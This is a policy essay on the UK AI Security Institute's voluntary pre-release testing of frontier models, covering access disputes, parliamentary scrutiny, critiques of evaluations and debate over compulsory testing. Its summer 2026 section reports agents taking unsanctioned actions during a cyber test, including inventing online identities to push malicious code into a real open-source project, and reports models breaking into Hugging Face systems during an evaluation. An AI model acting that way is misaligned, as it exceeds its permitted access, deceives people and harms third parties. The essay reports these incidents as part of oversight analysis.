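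Google defended the March release as "experimental". According to TIME, its head of product for Gemini said the company ran such releases in a limited way to collect feedback before the real launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the government bodies that test each model and give the dates. The definition of deployment matters because, if a developer can call a public model experimental, it can offer the institute "pre-deployment" access to a model that millions of people are already using.

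Google DeepMind was the only company that cooperated in Politico's account, but a year later it kept the institute waiting. In November 2025, Sunak told the columnist Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the testers in London. That may well have been true of OpenAI, but each company decided separately for each model, so cooperation on one launch didn't guarantee access to the next.

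### Access in 2026

In April 2026 the institute was probably closer than ever to what Sunak had described at Bletchley. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it held back from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after the announcement, which also weakens the old worry about delay, at least for a team that has already built its tests.

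That position lasted about five months, until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the British testers, which overlooks Claude 3. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic released more new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and described the request as standing policy.

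Meta had made almost the same argument in 2024, when it was easy to dismiss as an excuse. It was much harder to ignore when the White House made it, and Britain had little basis for objecting in the wording agreed at Bletchley.

The block lasted 17 days before the institute got its access back, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times relaying the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration withdrew its request, so American developers could again choose to share models with the institute before release.

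## Whether voluntary and mostly unpublished testing was enough

Even if every developer had handed over every model in good time, the institute could have missed a danger, or a company could have launched a model despite a danger the institute had found. In either case, the public would probably not have heard about it. MPs and outside researchers raised these problems in May 2024, within days of Hogarth's fourth report.

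### What Parliament asked to know

On 28 May 2024, with a general election approaching, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing team" and credited it with a decisive role in shaping British regulation, although the institute was not a regulator. But it called reports that companies were withholding unreleased models "a major concern", if accurate.

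Emran Mian, a senior official, had told the committee that the government wanted its own tests because companies might rush to market under commercial pressure, and relying on them alone meant "companies marking their own homework". This is a good reason to have a public tester, but it is also a reason for the institute to publish its findings, because if they stay private, the public has to trust officials instead of companies.

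The committee asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, what kind of tests it had run and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result or declined to. If a company had refused access, the government should name it and give the company's reasons. Ministers could have answered these questions without publishing a dangerous technique, and the answers would have shown whether the testing made any difference.

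On 17 April, before the committee reported, MPs asked Michelle Donelan in the Commons which models the institute would test before release, and she did not tell them. After the report, Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models it had been promised and got no reply, according to *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee published the formal response, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 10 January 2025, when Labour was in power. Ministers replied that the institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. Fourteen months after Bletchley, they were still trying to secure access agreements, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*.

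Ministers gave much the same answer a year later, when a parliamentarian asked more specifically whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied in January 2026 that, for commercial and security reasons, the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access.

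He hasn't kept to this rule himself. In May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), he told the Commons that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, and he named Anthropic's Mythos. In July he told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers also name the institute in their own launch documents, so the identity of a tested model can hardly be a serious secret once the model is public. Ministers may not want to publish a list because a missing company would stand out.

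### What a test of a model can miss

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the most developed criticism of the testing itself on 17 May 2024, after its researchers spoke to dozens of people working on evaluations. The researchers thought such tests were useful for exploring what a model can do but couldn't establish whether people would be safe using it.

Critics argue that a developer can train a model on the questions testers will ask, or choose the evaluations on which the model does well. They add that existing methods cover some risks much better than others and are particularly poor at detecting harm to minority groups.

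Developers keep adjusting their models, and a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. The researchers warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version and the public gets another.

Their main objection was that a general-purpose model's safety depends on where and how people use it, which would be true even if the tests were perfect and the version never changed. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and at what dose, but a general-purpose model might end up in a homework app or a benefits office. Testing GPT-4 therefore provides little information about an app built on it. The researchers wanted the institute to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them.

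This argument is convincing for harms such as bad advice or discrimination, but weaker for the dangers the institute mostly studied. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a company is unlikely to add that ability by accident when it uses the model to build a homework app. If the bare model can help, every product built on it depends on safeguards to prevent this. Laboratory testing is a sensible way to find out whether a model has the ability, although developers can increase its abilities later by giving it better tools.

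Such testing leaves out some harms, as xAI's chatbot Grok showed. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's work before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. It isn't clear that the institute failed, because Narayan had declined in January to say whether xAI gave it any access. Even with access, a test for cyber or biological risks would not have caught the problem.

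Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, acknowledged that its work had limits even in the areas it covered. He told TIME in January 2025 that the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". Irving said that greater confidence would take far more resources. Testers who get no dangerous answer may have asked the wrong question, given the model poor tools or stopped too early, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than a dangerous answer, which shows that the model can give one. This matters for any law that would make a launch depend on passing a test.

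In summer 2026, the testing itself also became a source of danger. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the incident that the institute disclosed. In 122 runs of a cyber test between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code.

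The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would not have encountered the same behaviour. But in the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A government test just before launch comes too late to prevent accidents during the developer's own testing.

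### Depending on the companies' goodwill

The Ada Lovelace researchers also objected that the institute could not stop a release or attach conditions to it, such as further tests or stronger safeguards. They compared this to testing medicines by the drug company's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. Many evaluators had told them that current tests suited companies better than the public, because companies naturally focus on performance and on failures that would embarrass them. The researchers concluded that testing was meaningful only if the state could keep a product off the market.

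Irving conceded part of this. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Even an honest tester can become too accommodating if, each time it considers publishing something awkward, it remembers that it will need access to the same company's next model.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already warned the government about regulatory capture of both Donelan's department and the institute. Regulatory capture is when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Donelan (2024) replied to the committee's report on 17 April, the same day that MPs questioned her about the models. The fear was reasonable, since the institute needed the companies' cooperation and had hired its research leaders from them, but it is much harder to show that capture happened. The institute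 published unwelcome results about safeguards in May 2024, but it used code names, which spared the companies any embarrassment.

A related worry arose in September 2026, when Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The case shows that a small group of people moves between the British government and the AI companies, but not that anyone influenced a test, since ARIA is separate from the institute.

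### The defence, and the evidence that models changed

The institute gave security and intellectual property as its reasons for often withholding results. Security is a good reason to withhold the tests themselves. Attackers could use a published method for defeating a safeguard, and developers could train on published questions, which is the kind of gaming that the Ada Lovelace researchers feared. But security doesn't explain why the government couldn't say, after a launch, that it had found a fault and whether the developer had fixed it.

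There is also a case for building expertise before passing laws. Jade Leung argued that only governments could legitimately decide how to handle these risks, and they can't decide well if only the companies understand the models. In early 2025 the institute was working on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would signal severe risk and could trigger stricter rules. The Commons committee had requested something similar. It wanted the government to publish its criteria for deciding to legislate, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether developers' models had met them.

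The most important part of the defence is that testing makes models safer. In a written answer in 2026, Narayan said that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he gave no example. A year earlier, TIME had concluded that the institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer.

The companies have provided better evidence than the ministers have. In September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards, and said they had fixed them. Companies have an interest in looking responsible, but they gain little by inventing faults in their own products, so these accounts are probably accurate. They support a narrower claim than Narayan's, because the testers mostly improved the defences around a model and did not change what the model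 could do. Neither company said it had held back a launch because of the findings.

### Whether to make testing compulsory

By mid-2024, both main parties had accepted that voluntary testing might not last. In February the Conservative government said it would consider binding rules for the most powerful systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". Labour went further in its election manifesto and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

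In its January 2025 response, the new government repeated the promise and said it would soon consult on "highly targeted" legislation. It also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that Parliament would establish it by law. This would not in itself give the institute the right to demand a model from a developer. According to Whittaker, the stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers.

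Ministers then gradually stopped promising a bill. In June 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the government would require testing before release, and the junior minister Feryal Clark replied in July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment. When another parliamentarian asked in October about the effect of such a requirement, Narayan described the institute's voluntary work with developers. By February 2026 he was defending the existing system in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain had no approval system for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He said it was "an appropriate starting position" for regulators to enforce the law mostly after release and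 for the institute to help companies reduce risks beforehand.

The comparison with medicine helps both sides less than it seems. The Ada Lovelace researchers wanted the state to be able to block models, but they also argued that current tests can't show whether a model is safe. A regulator that required proof of safety might have to block every model, while one that required proof of danger would approve any model it had tested badly. The researchers answered that regulators in other industries get better evidence because they can refuse approval. They were more cautious in a later study, which, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, listed the possibility of blocking a release as one of several incentives for companies to take evaluation seriously.

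A right to demand access to models is easier to defend than a right to block their release, because it doesn't require a standard that models must pass. The researchers proposed making access to models, training data and documentation a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. But a developer could launch later in Britain or not at all. Parliament would also have to decide what companies must submit, since the same model can behave very differently once it has tools, passwords and an internet connection.

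The incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate about legislation. In her September letter, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told companies not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but he still had no power to stop them.

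A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding AI cyber incidents and preventing repeats, with consultation and detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The law might cover a developer simply because a British energy company used its model.

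Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cited research that developers had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The gap suggests that stricter rules may lead developers to delay or withhold more models, but the British delays happened without any compulsory testing. If Smith has read the clause correctly, it could become the first legal basis for compulsory tests, even though the bill containing it is about hospitals, utilities and data centres.

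Burnham has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI bill. On 30 November he told senior MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The MP Liam Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence, which suggests that embedded experts would also need a right to publish.

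Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to these principles at their November 2027 summit, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has set no timetable for an AI bill. Unless ministers use the cyber bill first, the institute will probably spend at least another year testing models by invitation.
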